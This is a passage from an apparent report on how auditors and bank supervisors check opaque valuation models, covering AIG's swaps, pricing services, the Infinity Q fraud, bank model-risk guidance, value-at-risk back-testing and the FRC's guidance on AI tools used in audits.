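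The improvement may partly reflect changes in the inspections. CLS Blue Sky Blog points out that a falling rate would normally level off as it nears zero, but this one fell faster. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* reports that the results came from a mostly reconstituted board and inspection program.

The PCAOB's *Audit Focus* (2025) reports that its staff were still finding problems with estimates at firms that audit smaller companies. Some auditors never identified the significant assumptions, some only asked questions and redid the arithmetic, and some matched assumptions to a source without judging whether they were reasonable. This last fault closely resembles the piecemeal checking that Griffith and colleagues described a decade earlier.

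The Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, stresses in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* that a deficiency in an audit does not mean the accounts were wrong. Only one of the 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led to a company correcting its accounts. This is less reassuring for estimates, because when almost any value between $117.6 million and $133.3 million is acceptable, an auditor can do very little work on the $125 million figure without anyone ever proving it wrong.

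### AIG's credit default swaps

AIG Financial Products, a unit of the insurer American International Group (AIG), sold credit default swaps. For a fee, it promised to cover the buyer's losses if certain securities defaulted. At the end of 2007, its largest group of swaps covered $527 billion of debt. About $78 billion of that was slices of collateralized debt obligations, which are pools of bonds backed largely by mortgages. AIG insured only the safest slices, which would not lose money until the slices below them had been wiped out.

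Before the crisis, AIG relied on models that the economist Gary Gorton helped build to decide which swaps to sell. The models estimated how much AIG might have to pay for defaults, but not how far the market value of the swaps could fall or how much cash AIG might have to hand over as security in the meantime. In August 2007 the unit's head, Joseph Cassano, told investors that it was hard to imagine a realistic scenario in which the swaps lost a single dollar.

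AIG estimated the swaps' fair value by adapting a technique that the rating agency Moody's had published in 1996. The technique replaces a pool of related bonds with a smaller number of imaginary bonds that default independently, and somebody has to choose that number. Suppose a pool holds 100 bonds, each with a 5 percent chance of becoming worthless, and the insured slice loses money if more than 20 do. The chance of a loss is about 1 in 50 million if the bonds default independently, 1.2 percent if they behave like ten independent blocks of ten, and 5 percent if they all depend on house prices and default together.

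By late 2007 this choice mattered less, according to AIG's tests, because the model also used the prices of the underlying bonds, which were already very low. The value now depended heavily on what AIG called the negative basis adjustment, which assumed that a buyer would charge less to take over a swap than the prices of the insured securities implied. Such gaps between swaps and bonds do occur, and traders can measure them in a working market. But hardly anyone was trading these swaps, so the size of the adjustment had become an unobservable input.

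Meanwhile, AIG's customers were demanding collateral, which was evidence against its valuations. Many of the contracts required AIG to post collateral if the insured securities lost value. In late July 2007 the investment bank Goldman Sachs asked for about $1.8 billion. AIG disputed the prices behind the request and posted $450 million in August. Goldman kept asking for more, and by the end of November AIG had posted about $2 billion.

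AIG had some reason to resist Goldman's prices. Goldman stood to receive cash if they were low, other dealers valued some of the same securities higher, and the prices were estimates from a market with very few trades. But they came from an outside firm that traded such securities, and they contradicted AIG's confidence that it faced no loss. Under today's AS 2501, an auditor would have to weigh them as evidence even without accepting them as correct.

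AIG's auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), warned senior executives on November 29 that the company might have a material weakness in how it managed these risks. A material weakness is a flaw in a company's controls that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material error will go unnoticed. Six days later AIG told investors that the swaps had lost roughly $1.5 billion through November. It did not mention PwC's warning or say that the figure depended on the negative basis adjustment.

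On February 11, 2008, AIG disclosed that the loss through November was about $5.2 billion without the adjustment, which the company had dropped because it could not measure the amount reliably. AIG also announced that PwC had found a material weakness in how the company valued the swaps and oversaw that process. A common starting point for materiality is 5 percent of pre-tax income, which for AIG was $8.9 billion in 2007. The adjustment had been worth about $3.6 billion, or about eight times that threshold.

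People could question that input without a better explanation of the model. AIG's staff could say exactly what the adjustment was for, and their reasoning was plausible, but they had no adequate evidence for its size. The unit's controls made this lack of evidence harder to catch. Joseph St. Denis, its accounting policy officer, resigned in the fall of 2007 and later told Congress that Cassano had deliberately kept him out of the valuation. Federal prosecutors ended their investigation of Cassano in 2010 without bringing charges.

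AIG's final accounts for 2007 recorded a loss of $11.5 billion on the swaps. PwC gave a clean opinion on those accounts and an adverse opinion on the controls. AIG recorded another $28.6 billion loss in 2008, but house prices and credit markets had kept falling, so the 2007 figure was not necessarily wrong. In September 2008, rating agencies downgraded AIG, its customers demanded more collateral than it could provide, and the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion. Even a perfect fair value in December 2007 would not have shown how much cash AIG would need the following September.

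For Level 3 fair values, the rules require level 2 on the explanation scale, plus part of the scale's level 3 for critical estimates. Auditors can often reach level 4 because the company can give them its model, and they can reach level 5 in a case as simple as the water company. For inputs that no market shows, auditors rely on comparable sales, specialists' estimates, consistency with the company's other assumptions, and the prices of outsiders with money at stake.

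## Prices from third-party pricing services

A mutual fund has to price its own shares every business day, so it can't spend months arguing over the value of thinly traded securities, as AIG and Goldman Sachs could. It needs a value for everything it owns, including bonds that haven't traded for months. Funds commonly buy these values from a pricing service, a firm that supplies uniform prices for financial instruments to subscribers. The auditor then has to decide how much to find out about how the service produced them.

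### How a service values a bond that nobody has traded

ICE, the group that owns the New York Stock Exchange, publishes daily prices for more than 2.9 million instruments. It outlines its method in *Fixed Income Evaluated Pricing* (2025). Software collects trades, bids and dealers' quotes and turns them into prices by fixed rules, while a team of evaluators watches the results. If a bond has no trades, ICE uses trades in similar bonds.

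One common technique is matrix pricing, which estimates prices for bonds that don't trade from the prices of bonds that do. Bond Dealers of America's *Importance and Challenges of Accurate Bond Pricing* explains that the link is usually a spread, or difference in yield. Suppose a fund owns a small city's water bond that pays $5 a year for five years and then repays $100. This morning, buyers of similar bonds from larger cities accepted a yearly return of 4 percent. The pricing service adds a spread of half a percentage point because the small city is riskier and its bond is harder to sell. At 4.5 percent, the water bond is worth $102.20. With a spread of a full point, it would be worth $100.

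Derivatives such as swaps are private contracts, so a service usually needs a model to value them. The model combines market data with the contract's terms, which somebody has to enter correctly.

Pricing services keep the details of their methods secret because those details are what they sell. A rival that knew ICE's rules and its choice of comparable bonds could produce much the same prices. Even ICE's two-page factsheet, which is quite general, carries a notice about confidential information and trade secrets. ICE does not warrant that its valuations are free from errors. Many services outline their methods to subscribers, so an auditor can often learn that a service used matrix pricing, but not why it chose half a point.

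### More explanation where there is less trading

In 2011 the PCAOB set up a Pricing Sources Task Force of investors, companies, auditors, brokers and pricing services to study instruments that seldom trade. According to Compliance Week, the task force thought that an audit of a pricing service's controls could help, but that auditors would still need their own evidence of value. The current rules, in an appendix to the PCAOB's AS 2501, require more explanation when there is less evidence from trading.

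| What has traded recently | What the auditor has to evaluate |
|---|---|
| The same instrument, in an active market | Whether the price reflects the market on the date of the accounts |
| Only similar instruments | How the service finds those trades, decides they are comparable and uses them |
| Neither | Whether the service's method is appropriate and its inputs are reasonable, including inputs no market shows |

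The water bond falls in the middle row. The fund's auditor would ask how the service chose the larger cities' bonds and how it used their prices to estimate this one. If the fund owns 400 similar bonds that the service values by the same process, the auditor can evaluate that process once for the whole group. The PCAOB made this explicit after commenters worried that auditors would have to evaluate each bond separately.

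The reliability of any service's price also depends on the service's experience with that type of instrument, whether its method complies with the accounting rules, and whether the client's managers can control or significantly influence the service. A client's right to challenge a price does not by itself count as influence, but a small service that earns most of its income from one fund group deserves the same suspicion as HIH's actuary. If a client or auditor hires a service to value one instrument that it does not routinely price, the rules on specialists apply instead.

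One commenter called parts of this unrealistic because auditors sometimes cannot get the details of a service's method, data and assumptions, and thought smaller companies and audit firms would suffer most. In the SEC notice, the PCAOB answered that the auditor could then get a price from another source, look for public data on similar trades, or make an independent estimate. These alternatives work for the water bond but are less helpful for an instrument in the bottom row, since another service may be just as secretive and an independent estimate needs the same missing inputs. Large audit firms have an advantage because their central pricing desks study the services once on behalf of all their audit teams, and the PCAOB did not change that practice.

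Some prices are quotes from a broker or dealer. The best evidence is a recent, binding quote, free of disclaimers, from an unrelated dealer who regularly trades that type of instrument. A quote of "around 97, for indication only" is weaker evidence because the dealer has not promised to buy at 97 and loses nothing if the price is wrong.

A subscriber may not know that a price is just one broker's quote. In December 2020, ICE's pricing business agreed to pay $8 million to settle charges over prices that each came from a single broker, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC (2020)). The SEC found that weak controls over these quotes had affected prices for more than 40,000 securities since at least 2015, and that some of the prices did not reasonably reflect the securities' value. According to Proskauer's *Asset Manager Considerations After SEC's Pricing Data Case*, clients would have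 found it very hard to tell which prices ICE had evaluated and which it had passed on from a broker, and they paid the same fee for both. ICE stopped supplying single-broker prices in September 2020.

### Agreement in place of explanation

Paragraph .A8 of the appendix lets auditors learn less about each service's methods and inputs if they obtain prices from several services. Four conditions apply:

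1. The instrument, or one substantially similar to it, has traded recently.
2. Several services routinely price that type of instrument.
3. Their prices are reasonably consistent.
4. The prices generally rest on inputs that a market shows.

If any condition fails, the auditor has to pick a representative price and evaluate the method and inputs behind it.

This rule openly accepts corroboration in place of explanation, and the PCAOB relaxed it further during the consultation. The 2017 proposal included another condition, about the services' valuation methods, but the board dropped it after commenters objected that auditors could hardly check it while also learning less about those methods. The board also clarified that "several" means more than two.

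The board did not go as far as some commenters wanted. One argued that it was enough for several services to price the instrument routinely and for their prices to be consistent. Another suggested removing outliers and averaging the remaining prices. The board rejected averaging because it can hide wide disagreement and ignores which price is the best evidence. If three services value a bond at $88, $101 and $102, the average is $97, which none of them supports. The service at $88 may be the only one that noticed the issuer is in trouble.

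Three prices that agree are also weaker evidence than they look if the services make the same mistakes. Suppose each service's price for a $100 bond has an error with a standard deviation of $3, which means that about two thirds of its errors are smaller than $3 in either direction. Let r be the correlation between the services' errors, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. For three services,

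standard deviation of the average's error = 3 × √((1 + 2r) / 3)

The table also gives the average gap between the highest and lowest of the three prices, assuming the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution.

| Correlation between errors | Standard deviation of the average's error | Average gap between highest and lowest price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.73 | $5.08 |
| 0.5 | $2.45 | $3.59 |
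| 0.9 | $2.90 | $1.61 |

If the errors are unrelated, the average of three prices is much more accurate than a single price. At a correlation of 0.9, it is barely more accurate, and adding seven more services would only reduce the error from $2.90 to $2.86. The auditor can see only the right-hand column. As the errors become more alike, the prices move closer together and look more convincing, but their average becomes less accurate.

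The 0.9 is an illustration, and the true figure must vary a lot between types of bond. But the services draw on similar material. ICE uses reported trades and dealers' quotes. EDI's *Worldwide Fixed Income Evaluated Pricing* describes a service that collects trade reports and extracts prices from dealers' emails to investors. SIX's *Evaluated Pricing Service* describes one that relies on market quotes and data from brokers who arrange trades between dealers. If a dealer sends the same optimistic quote to everyone, three services may repeat it and an auditor may count it three times. Two AI models trained on much the same text could likewise share mistakes.

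The conditions in .A8 that concern trades and observable inputs guard against this. If a bond sold yesterday for $98, three services that all start from that trade will have highly correlated errors, but the errors will be small because somebody paid that price. Agreement then mainly shows that none of the services has made a separate mistake, such as entering the wrong maturity date. The commenter who wanted only two conditions would also have let agreement substitute for trades, but when nothing has traded, three services can agree closely on a price that is $10 too high.

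### Infinity Q

Infinity Q Capital Management, an investment adviser in New York, ran a mutual fund for ordinary investors and a hedge fund for institutions. Both held many variance swaps, which are private contracts with banks that pay according to how much something, often a share index, moves in price. In a corridor variance swap, a day's movement counts only if the index is inside an agreed range.

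Infinity Q told investors and its auditor that BVAL, a valuation service run by the data company Bloomberg, priced these swaps without any input from Infinity Q. In fact, its founder and chief investment officer, James Velissaris, chose the model for each swap, entered the terms and selected the market data. He could also edit the code of the custom models that Bloomberg's engineers had written for unusual contracts.

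The SEC's *Complaint* (2022) described how Velissaris used each of these powers. One swap counted the days when an index was above 2,333.8 and below 3,667.4. Velissaris changed the "and" in the code to "or." Every number meets at least one of those conditions, so every day counted, and the swap's value rose by about $5 million. He gave another swap a start date ten months too early. Infinity Q valued it at more than $15 million in July 2020, but at about $5 million in August, after the date was corrected. The code multiplied variance by the number of business days in a year, normally 252, and for some swaps he raised that number as high as 430.

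He also valued some corridor swaps with a model for ordinary variance swaps that ignores the corridor. In June 2019 Bloomberg told him about a new standard model for corridor swaps, whose code users could not edit. By the end of November 2020 he was using it for only 24 of the mutual fund's 156 corridor swaps. He could also choose among as many as 90 sets of market data. In one case he used prices from 10 a.m. for a swap that gained from volatility and prices from 4 p.m. for one that lost from it, although both depended on the same index and ended on the same day.

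After the fraud came to light, the mutual fund's board and Infinity Q's new managers each hired a valuation firm to work out what the funds had really been worth.

| End of month | Mutual fund, as reported | Mutual fund, recalculated | Mutual fund overstated by | Hedge fund overstated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | $429 million | $400 million | 7% | 12% |
| December 2019 | $770 million | $678 million | 14% | 16% |
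| March 2020 | $1,052 million | $635 million | 66% | 137% |
| September 2020 | $1,635 million | $1,149 million | 42% | 84% |
| December 2020 | $1,808 million | $1,399 million | 29% | 70% |

In September 2020 the two funds together were overstated by about $1 billion. The recalculated values are also model estimates, but later events support them. The funds eventually sold their swaps and similar contracts for hundreds of millions of dollars less than the BVAL values, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Founder And Former Chief Investment Officer Of Infinity Q Sentenced*. A hurried sale can fetch less than fair value, so the swaps that ran to maturity are better evidence. The mutual fund valued one of these at more than $22 million in its August 2020 accounts. The valuation firm valued it at $4.6 million, and the swap paid about $4 million that December.

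### How the fraud came to light

SEC staff began asking Infinity Q for documents in May 2020. They interviewed Velissaris twice that November, and he did not mention that he could edit the code. Infinity Q gave them screenshots that showed the terms he had entered but left out the code beneath. Bloomberg then gave the staff read-only access to the portfolios. Around January 15, 2021, the staff found the "or," changed it back in a simulation and saw the value drop. The mutual fund halted withdrawals in February. Velissaris pleaded guilty to securities fraud in 2022, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison in 2023.

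Some warning signs were visible without the code. The two funds sometimes recorded the same swap at different values, such as $8.5 million in one and $10.7 million in the other. In its public filings, the mutual fund reported some values that required volatility to be negative, which is impossible. Infinity Q valued one swap at $15.8 million at the end of May 2020, while the bank on the other side put it at about $72,000 a day later. As with AIG, the banks backed their lower values with demands for cash. The SEC later charged Infinity Q's chief risk officer with failing to respond properly to red flags.

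### What the auditor did

EisnerAmper audited the mutual fund and gave its August 2020 accounts a clean opinion. The SEC censured EisnerAmper in *In the Matter of EisnerAmper LLP* (2026), which the firm settled without admitting or denying the findings. The audit team correctly identified the values of these swaps, which were Level 3 assets, as a significant risk and a fraud risk. But it did not learn enough about how Infinity Q used BVAL or who could change the data in it, and it relied on what Infinity Q and the fund's administrator said about the valuation process.

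The team's tests had the same weakness. They looked like separate checks, but Velissaris controlled part of the evidence for each one. The team planned to compare the terms of selected swaps with the contracts but never checked the corridors. It recalculated values with a model from Velissaris that left out the corridors. It also tried to use later events, by comparing what swaps eventually paid with their BVAL values on the day of sale, but it got those values from Velissaris.

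Velissaris also deceived EisnerAmper. When it picked the $22 million swap for an outside specialist to revalue, he widened the corridor in the term sheet, which summarizes the contract. The specialist's model accounted for corridors, but it used the forged one and produced a value close to Infinity Q's. The obvious defense was to get the term sheet from the bank. By February 2021, during the hedge fund's audit, EisnerAmper had noticed that term sheets were being replaced. It had also asked for a test of whether the terms in BVAL matched the contracts, but Velissaris resisted.

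The SEC did not fine EisnerAmper, citing the firm's prompt remedial work. EisnerAmper's teams must now consult its national office whenever such a value comes from a model, including a pricing service's model. PCAOB inspectors found serious deficiencies in three of the five EisnerAmper audits they reviewed in 2023 and in none of the six they reviewed in 2025, though both samples are small (PCAOB, 2026).

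### Who controls the inputs

BVAL did not protect investors because the client could change the inputs to its models. The fund's administrator nearly recognized this problem. In April 2018 it told Infinity Q that any value it did not download directly from the service counted as Infinity Q's own, even if it came from the service's models, because Infinity Q could change the inputs. The administrator therefore downloaded the values itself. This prevented anyone from changing a value after it left BVAL, but Velissaris was changing the inputs BVAL used to calculate it.

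The appendix to AS 2501 took effect too late for the August 2020 accounts, and it might not have helped much. Under it, auditors consider whether managers can influence the pricing service, and Velissaris could not influence Bloomberg. It is also written for uniform prices that go to many subscribers, while these prices depended on what one subscriber had entered. An auditor would have done better to treat them as the company's own estimates, made with rented software, and to test the data and the model. One man at Infinity Q did both the trading and the valuing, and he could edit the models. The older rules already told auditors to consider whether those two jobs are separate and how secure the models are against changes.

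Trying different inputs would probably have exposed him. An auditor at the terminal could have narrowed a swap's corridor and seen that the value did not move, because the code contained "or". A better explanation of BVAL's mathematics would not have exposed him, since the standard models were sound.

For prices from pricing services, the rules accept level 1 on the explanation scale when the same instrument trades actively and require level 2 otherwise. Paragraph .A8 lets auditors accept somewhat less than level 2 if several services agree and recent trades support their prices. Because the services keep their pricing rules secret, auditors seldom reach level 4 and instead rely on trades, other services' prices, and the service's experience and independence from the client.

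## Bank models and their validation

A bank usually keeps a loan until the borrower repays it, and for most loans no pricing service or dealer quotes a price. The bank records the amount owed and deducts an allowance for the losses it expects. At a large bank, the allowance comes from statistical models that the bank built or bought. Auditors must decide whether the allowance is reasonable, but the most detailed rules on checking such models come from bank supervisors.

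### From loans to an allowance

Older accounting rules made banks wait for evidence of a loss before recording it. After the 2008 financial crisis, standard-setters told banks to record the losses they expect. The international rule, IFRS 9, took effect in 2018. The American one, known as CECL (current expected credit losses), took effect for the largest listed companies in 2020 and for other companies in 2023. Banks often use the same formula under both:

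expected loss = probability of default × loss given default × exposure at default

Suppose a bank has made 1,000 small-business loans of $200,000 each, an exposure of $200 million. It expects 2 percent of the borrowers to default in the next year and expects to lose 40 percent of what each defaulter owes.

0.02 × 0.40 × $200 million = $1.6 million

While the loans are healthy, IFRS 9 requires an allowance only for defaults in the next 12 months, so the bank records $1.6 million. CECL requires an allowance for defaults over the whole life of the loans from the first day. If the bank expects 5 percent of the borrowers to default before the loans end, its allowance is $4 million, ignoring repayments and discounting. If it then forecasts a recession and raises its estimate to 7 percent, the allowance rises to $5.6 million.

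The 5 percent is the hard part for an auditor to check, because it may come from a model with dozens of inputs, fitted to years of loan records and combined with a forecast of unemployment. Banks normally have people who did not build the model check that it works as intended, which is called validation. Auditors who test the bank's process can treat validation as one of its controls, read the validators' report and concentrate on the weaknesses it lists. But the report is the bank's own evidence, so the auditors still have to test some of the work themselves.

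Supervisors also differ slightly from auditors because they care most about whether the bank will survive. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) let banks deal with an uncertain model by adjusting its output conservatively. A footnote required any adjustment to a figure in published accounts to comply with accounting rules. Adding an extra $1 million to the allowance for loan losses as a precaution might make the bank safer, but it would also understate the bank's profit.

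### The 2011 guidance

The Federal Reserve issued this guidance, known as SR 11-7, jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another bank supervisor, adopted it in 2017. The guiding principle of SR 11-7 was "effective challenge," meaning that objective and informed people criticize a model and can get it changed. According to the Federal Reserve, this depends on incentives, competence and influence. For example, a validator has the wrong incentives if their bonus depends on the volume of new loans, and has no influence if the lending department can ignore them.

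The OCC (2011) published the full text, which divides validation into three elements.

To assess conceptual soundness, validators examine whether the model's design and assumptions suit its purpose. With the small-business model, they would ask why it uses a borrower's cash balance, whether the loan records cover a recession, and whether past borrowers resemble current ones. They would also change the inputs slightly. If reducing a bakery's cash balance by 1 percent doubles its estimated chance of default, the model is probably unstable.

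Ongoing monitoring begins when the bank starts to use the model. Staff check that the incoming data are still accurate and that nobody has changed the code without approval. They count how often loan officers override the model, since frequent overrides suggest that it needs revision. They also benchmark the model by comparing its inputs and outputs with other data or another model. The OCC cautioned that a close match could give a bank false comfort, as can agreement between pricing services that share the same errors.

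Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what later happened. Back-testing is a form of outcomes analysis that makes this comparison over a period the developers did not use to build the model. If the small-business model predicted 20 defaults in a year and 45 occurred, the bank would have to find out whether the difference was bad luck or the model had left something out.

A bank was supposed to do all three, so it had to examine a model's design even when the forecasts were accurate. It also had to review each model at least once a year and document it well enough for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it worked, its limitations and its main assumptions.

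JPMorgan Chase's model validation process failed to catch an elementary mistake in 2012. In January of that year its Chief Investment Office, which was over a limit on its trading risk, switched to a new risk model that cut its reported risk by about half. The model ran on spreadsheets that staff filled in by copying and pasting. The bank's investigation later found that one formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates, although the modeler had meant to divide by their average. If a rate rises from 4 to 6 percent, the change of 2 points is 40 percent of the average but 20 percent of the sum, so the formula halved every change it measured.

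The bank's reviewers had approved the model. The office lost more than $6 billion that year, mainly because its bets on credit derivatives were so large, but the model made those bets look safer. In 2011, supervisors had singled out spreadsheets as particularly prone to model risk. The model's complete logic was available inside the bank, and recalculating one cell by hand would have exposed the error.

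### Vendors' black boxes

Many banks buy their models from vendors, which often keep the code secret. Under the 2011 guidance, banks should validate these models on the same principles as their own. They should get the vendor to explain the model's design and intended use, disclose its assumptions and limitations, and supply test results. The OCC accepted that banks without access to the code might have to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking. Banks also had to compare the model's forecasts with their own results and plan for the vendor going out of business.

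Banks and vendors then disagreed about how much vendors had to reveal. Becker's *Black box blues* reported that the Federal Reserve had warned banks to validate vendors' risk models properly before the next round of stress tests, in which supervisors estimate how banks would fare in a severe recession. Banks asked vendors to reveal how their models worked, and the vendors refused to varying degrees. Some banks feared they would miss the deadline.

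Like pricing services, vendors have a sound commercial reason to keep their models secret, but the bank bears the loss if a model is wrong. The substitutes in the guidance only partly solve this problem. A bank can change the inputs to see how a vendor's model responds to lower cash balances, but this test will not reveal that the vendor built the model on loans from six prosperous years. For that, the bank needs a description of the data, which the vendor can usually provide without sharing any code.

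### The rules since April 2026

On April 17, 2026, the three supervisors replaced the 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. It keeps effective challenge and the same kinds of checks but is less demanding in several places.

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | Evidence for every modeling choice, including the theory | A review of theory may be important for some models, while interpretability measures or benchmarking may be more practical for others |
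| Vendor models without code | Rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking | Understand the design, data and performance, then monitor the model and compare outcomes |
| Regular review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Banks covered | All banks the agencies supervise, in proportion to size and model use | Mostly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Consequence of ignoring it | Supervisors expected banks to follow it | No supervisory criticism for that alone |

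The change to conceptual soundness matters most for neural networks. Suppose a bank uses one to score small businesses, and it gives a bakery a 6 percent chance of default. The validators have no theory of why the network's thousands of weights produce that figure. They could instead compare the network with a simpler model or use a post hoc explanation, which might show that late payments and falling sales affected the score most. The agencies do not define "interpretability measures" or require them to describe the network's internal mechanism, so a post hoc explanation would presumably qualify.

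Such an explanation can reveal an obvious fault, such as a score that depends heavily on the day of the week the bakery applied. It is weaker evidence that the network is sound, because different explanation methods can rank the same inputs differently for the same score, and none of them shows how the network would score a kind of business that was not in its training data. The agencies have nevertheless accepted that when theory is of little help, a bank may judge a model's design partly by the model's behavior.

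Banks can also use vendors' models, although the Federal Reserve acknowledges that they may not receive the code, data or methodology they would have for their own. It still treats understanding how the vendor designed the model and what data went into it as part of sound practice. That may be difficult if the vendor withholds this information, and the guidance does not specify how much understanding is enough.

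Supervisors will no longer criticize a bank just for disregarding any of this, but they can still act if the bank manages its models so poorly that it breaks a law or engages in an unsafe or unsound practice. The change makes a bank's validation less predictable for auditors, who cannot assume that two large banks have done similar work. The Federal Reserve lists errors in financial statements among the possible results of model risk. The PCAOB's rules on estimates bind the auditor whatever the bank's supervisor requires, so an auditor who finds the validation thin has to test the model more or make an independent estimate.

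### Generative and agentic AI

SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI, which produces text and other content, or agentic AI, which takes actions such as making payments. The agencies describe both as novel and rapidly evolving. A bank can therefore apply the guidance to a neural network that scores loans, but not to a language model that reads a bakery's accounts and writes a recommendation to lend. The bank has to choose its own controls for the language model, even if both systems affect the same loan.

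The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the guidance, promised a request for information "in the near future" on model risk in general and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic systems. In June, supervisors were questioning banks privately, and The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026) still described the formal request as planned. The OCC's *2026 news releases* (2026) through December 4 and *2026 bulletins* (2026) through December 2 include no such request, so its detailed questions are unknown. An earlier request came out in March 2021, before ChatGPT. It asked how institutions used AI, how they controlled it and what difficulties they had met, according to regreport.info's *Agencies’ RFI asks how financial institutions use AI for fraud prevention* (2021).

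On November 4, the OCC (2026) issued a framework for its examiners, aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems. It uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, following an executive order. Under the framework, a bank's controls could become stricter as the consequences of a failure grow, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

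Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes a framework in which a bank could classify a use of AI by several factors, including explainability, whether the decision is reversible, and how much the system does by itself. The framework also suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. But it creates no requirements for banks, and neither it nor SR 26-2 sets a minimum level of explanation for a language model.

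### The value-at-risk back-test

Under a much older test, supervisors judge a model almost entirely by its results. In 1996 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, allowed banks to use their own models to calculate how much capital to hold against trading losses. Each model produced a daily figure called value-at-risk. If a bank's value-at-risk is $10 million at 99 percent confidence, its trading loss should exceed $10 million on only one day in 100. A day with a larger loss is called an exception.

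The bank counts its exceptions over 250 trading days, about a year. A sound model should have 2.5 on average (250 × 0.01). The committee divided the possible counts into three zones:

- **Green, 0 to 4 exceptions.** The result gives the supervisor no particular reason to doubt the model.
- **Yellow, 5 to 9.** The model may be sound or poor, so the bank has to explain the exceptions and usually has to hold more capital.
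- **Red, 10 or more.** The supervisor presumes that the model is faulty.

Under the 1996 rules, a bank in the green zone had to hold capital of at least three times its average value-at-risk, and a bank in the red zone at least four times. The committee later chose a different measure for setting capital but kept value-at-risk for back-testing.

Under the back-test, a bank has to explain more only when its results look bad. A bank in the yellow zone has to say whether each exception came from wrong data or code, a model that measures some risk poorly, bad luck, or trades made during the day. A bank with two exceptions does not have to do this.

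To see how reliable the zones are, let p be the true chance of an exception on any day, and assume that the days are independent. The chance of exactly k exceptions in 250 days is then

P(k) = [250! / (k! × (250 − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(250 − k)

Adding up these chances for each zone gives the following results.

| True chance of an exception each day | Average exceptions a year | Green | Yellow | Red |
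|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (a sound model) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A sound model lands outside the green zone 10.8 percent of the time, or about one year in nine. A model with a 2 percent exception rate, twice what it should be, lands inside the green zone 43.9 percent of the time. If 80 of 100 banks had the sound model and 20 had the poor one, about 80 banks would end the year in the green zone, and about nine of those would have the poor model.

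The missed errors tend to be modest. If daily results follow a bell curve, the 2 percent model reports $10 million when it should report about $11.3 million. The 5 percent model reports $10 million when it should report about $14.1 million, but it almost never stays in the green zone.

More data would help. Over 1,000 days, a limit of 14 exceptions would wrongly flag a sound model about 8 percent of the time and miss the model with a 2 percent exception rate about 10 percent of the time. But 1,000 trading days take four years, and by then the bank may have changed both the model and what it trades.

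The count also leaves out the size and timing of losses. A loss of $10.1 million and a loss of $400 million each count as one exception. Four exceptions in one week leave a bank in the green zone, even though they suggest the model reacts too slowly when markets become turbulent. For this reason, the OCC told banks in 2011 to look for clusters of exceptions and to test how well the model predicted losses at other confidence levels.

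### When results can stand in for explanation

The back-test is useful evidence because a trading desk produces a result every day, the model stays much the same through the year, and everyone can agree on what counts as an error. Few other models in this report meet all three conditions.

The bank can check the small-business model against a full set of one-year results only once a year. The model's 1,000 borrowers also don't provide 1,000 independent tests, because a recession hurts most of them together. Ten good years would reveal little about how many will default in a bad one. A full test can take years, as it can for an insurer's reserves. The OCC advised banks with long forecasts to add early-warning measures, such as trends in performance over shorter periods, but not to replace back-testing with them.

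Replacing a model midway through the year complicates validation because half of that year's results come from the old model. Under the 2011 guidance, banks were supposed to test the old and adjusted models against the same outcomes before switching. A bank can also run the new model on past data, which is faster, but overfitting may make the results look too good. A language model that its vendor updates every few months raises the same difficulty, and the bank may not know exactly what changed.

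Even when results are frequent and the model is stable, someone has to be able to recognize an error. Everyone would count a trading loss above $10 million as an exception. A language model may recommend a loan to the bakery because it misread the accounts, and the bakery may still repay. The bank can count misquoted figures, but two experienced loan officers may disagree about whether the reasoning was sound.

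The 2011 guidance called for levels 2 and 3 on the explanation scale for a bank's own models, and validators could normally reach level 4 because the bank had the code. It accepted level 3 for vendors' models, plus as much of level 2 as the vendor would disclose. SR 26-2 recommends much the same without enforcing it, and neither document requires level 5. The value-at-risk back-test by itself needs only level 1 and a long series of daily results. Loan allowances have no such series, so auditors rely more on their own tests of the data and assumptions, on benchmarks, and on the bank's independent validators.

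## AI tools used in company audits

In the earlier cases, the opaque system belonged to the company being audited or one of its suppliers, and the auditor checked it from outside. Audit firms now run their own AI systems to flag suspicious bookkeeping entries, read contracts and summarize documents. Each firm has to decide how much explanation it needs from its own tools. The most detailed advice comes from Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which also inspects the country's largest audit firms.

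### Explaining behavior instead of mechanism

In June 2025 the UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) issued *AI in audit*, which includes guidance on how firms should document AI tools. *AI in audit* defines explainability as the extent to which people can understand a tool's behavior or decisions, and distinguishes this from understanding the tool's inner processing. For tools built on neural networks, the FRC accepts approximate or post hoc explanations of how inputs influence outputs. How much explanation is appropriate depends on what the firm uses the tool for.

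An audit firm that buys an AI tool may be unable to learn how the vendor designed it. The firm then has to use whatever information it can get to judge whether the tool is explainable enough. It may also rely on an independent opinion that the tool works as intended, much as auditors rely on another auditor's report about a payroll processor.

Checking a tool's output can reduce how much an auditor needs to know about the tool. If an auditor uses a language model to research a company's industry and traces every statement back to the cited source, the UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) thinks the firm may reasonably record less about how the tool works. Its guidance is not binding, and inspectors still judge firms only against the existing standards.

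### A journal entry posted at 11 p.m.

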